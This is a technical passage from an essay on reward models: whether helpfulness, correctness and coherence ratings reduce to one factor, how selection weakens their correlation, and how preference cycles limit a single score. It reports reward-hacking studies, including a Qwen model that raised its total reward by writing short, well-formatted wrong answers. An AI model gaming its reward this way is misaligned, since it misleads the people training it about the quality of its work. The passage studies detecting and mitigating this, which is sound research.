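The bound applies only to the average across attributes. If five attributes have $\beta$ values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5, then $c$ is 0.5, yet the fifth attribute tends to fall by half a point for every point the preference score rises. The theorem also assumes that the covariances between the preference score and the attribute ratings sum to a positive number. This is reasonable for ordinary chat but could fail on dangerous requests, where a preference for doing what the user asks conflicts with safety.

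A higher lower bound also does not guarantee a higher average attribute score. If $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, and responses A and B have preference scores of 2 and 1, their average attribute scores must be at least 0 and −0.5, but the actual averages could be 0.1 for A and 1.4 for B. The algebra of the proof also gives an upper bound, $c\,r_s + \varepsilon$, so A is certain to have the higher average only if its preference score exceeds B's by more than $2\varepsilon/c$, which is 4 in this example.

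In practice $\varepsilon$ is probably large, because preference training spreads the features mainly along one line. The other directions have very little variance, and an eigenvalue of 0.0001 multiplies $\varepsilon$ by 100. $\varepsilon$ is zero only when every attribute head is a multiple of the preference head. The theorem therefore gives a strong guarantee only if the attributes already reduce to one factor, so it cannot be evidence that they do.

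Zhang and colleagues' second theorem supports joint training in a different way. Ratings and pairs both provide information about the same backbone parameters, so training on both reduces the error from limited data. This assumes that one set of parameters is ideal for both kinds of label. Their tests show some conflict at the extremes, as the preference head did slightly worse than one trained alone when the attribute loss had ten times the weight of the preference loss.

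### Why a correlation of 0.94 may not be enough

Selecting responses by one attribute also selects for any attribute that correlates with it. Suppose helpfulness and correctness are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, and a developer keeps the most helpful of $n$ responses. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected gains in standard deviations are

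$$\mathbb{E}[\text{helpfulness}] = m_n, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{correctness}] = \rho\, m_n$$

For 100 responses, $m_n$ is 2.51. With the HelpSteer2 correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness, selecting on helpfulness gives an expected gain in correctness of 2.36 standard deviations, 6 percent less than selecting on correctness directly.

The loss appears later, when the remaining responses are all good. Write correctness as $\rho$ times helpfulness plus an independent part with variance $1 - \rho^2$. If selection narrows the spread of helpfulness to a fraction $u$ of its original standard deviation, the independent part keeps its full variance, and the correlation becomes

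$$\rho' = \frac{\rho\, u}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2 u^2}}$$

| Remaining spread of helpfulness | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 |

If the developer keeps the best of 100 responses to each of many prompts, the spread of helpfulness scores among the responses kept is about 0.43 of the original, and the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.77. If the spread is 0.3 of the original, helpfulness explains 42 percent of the variance in correctness, down from 89 percent. A single score that filters out bad responses well can therefore rank good ones poorly.

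The HelpSteer datasets may show this effect, since coherence ratings in the second dataset bunched near the top of the scale. By the formula, the correlation between coherence and helpfulness would drop from 0.63 to 0.50 if the spread of coherence ratings fell to about 0.7 of its earlier value. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible.

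Under these assumptions, selecting for helpfulness never lowers correctness on average. If training raises one and lowers the other, the relationship between them must have changed, because the language model now writes responses unlike those the developer used to compute the correlation. The developer can't rule out such a change using a correlation measured before training.

### Reward hacking as a test of dimensionality

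Training a language model against a reward can reveal differences between attributes that don't show up in ordinary responses. If one factor drove every score, each attribute's gain in standard deviations would roughly equal the trained score's gain times the attribute's original correlation with that score. If an attribute gains much less than this, or falls, part of it must be separate from the common factor, and training has left that part unchanged or made it worse.

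Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained a Gemma 2B language model against an ordinary preference model and then scored its responses with SMORM's five attribute heads. Complexity and verbosity rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. When they trained it against SMORM's preference head instead, all five rose. The first result shows that the scores vary along at least two dimensions, which match the groups seen in the human ratings. The second is less informative, because the preference head and the attribute heads share features, so their scores could rise together even if the responses did not improve.

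The stand-in for true quality used in the ODIN test gave a more independent measure. When the prompts came from the same source as the preference data, this measure rose throughout training against SMORM. Against the ordinary Gemma-based preference model, it rose slowly and then fell, even as that model's own score kept rising. With prompts from a different source, SMORM again did better than the alternatives, both in reinforcement learning and in picking the best of many responses. GPT-4o compared answers to 500 prompts and preferred the language model trained with SMORM's preference head in 75.7 percent of cases and the one trained with the ordinary model in 23.8 percent.

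Attribute ratings did not always help. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models. When used to pick the best of many responses to prompts from a different source, this average did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weak. With a Mistral 7B backbone, the ordinary preference model showed no clear reward hacking on such prompts. The benefit of attributes in these experiments seems to come from better features and may shrink as the backbone improves.

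When scores really are separate, training on their sum can raise the total while lowering one of them. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards. Its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 55.9 percent before training and 37.5 percent after. When they adjusted the weights during training to favour whichever reward was low, unstable or no longer improving, accuracy reached 60.7 percent.

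Yuan and colleagues then repeated the comparison with ArmoRM's helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores as the three rewards. Here the weights hardly mattered, as equal weights raised the average of the three scores from 57.91 to 78.92 and adjusted weights raised it to 79.50. The researchers attribute the small difference to the high correlation among the scores, which leaves little imbalance to correct.

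The contrast suggests that these three ArmoRM heads stay close to one factor even under training, while the mathematics rewards do not. But ArmoRM provided both the reward and the evaluation, so a bad response that scored well on all three heads would have counted as a success. Every version also trained on all three scores. The missing experiment is to train a language model on the helpfulness head alone, compare the other heads' gains with the expected ones, and have people check the facts in the responses.

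### What a single score makes easier, and what it gives up

The main argument for one score is the quality and quantity of its training data. Preference datasets are often far larger than HelpSteer2, whose human ratings Zhang and colleagues say take too much work to scale easily. UltraFeedback has more attribute ratings, but they come from a language model, and with Gemma the attribute heads trained alone did better on the smaller human dataset. HelpSteer2's annotators also agreed poorly about coherence and complexity, so dropping these two attributes gives up the least reliable labels.

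The argument for several scores is strongest when people want different things. Suppose one person cares only about correctness, another about brevity and a third about tone, and three responses rank as follows:

| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

Suppose two of three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single score can reproduce this cycle, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show how this affects a reward model trained on everyone's choices together. If each of these preferences has probability two-thirds, fitting them would require three score gaps of $\log 2$, which add up to $3\log 2$ around the cycle. For any single score, the gaps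 around the cycle must add up to zero. The best-fitting single score therefore rates all three equally and predicts 50 percent for every pair.

Separate attribute scores would solve this problem, but only with a different set of weights for each person. Any one set of weights produces a single score, and ArmoRM's gate does not help because it gives everyone who asks the same question the same weights. A cycle in majority preferences would also be evidence against a general quality factor. If everyone's choices depended only on one shared quality, with random error, the majority would always prefer the response with more of it, so no cycle could form.

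Dong and colleagues also prove that richer features have two opposing effects on the loss of a single-score model. Such features lower one part of the loss by letting the model distinguish responses it had treated as the same, but raise the other part by exposing more disagreements that no single score can fit. In tests on synthetic data and three real preference datasets (jokes, sushi and chatbot answers), the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of feature dimensions. A single-score model that stops improving as its backbone gets better may therefore have reached the limit of what one score can express about a group's preferences.
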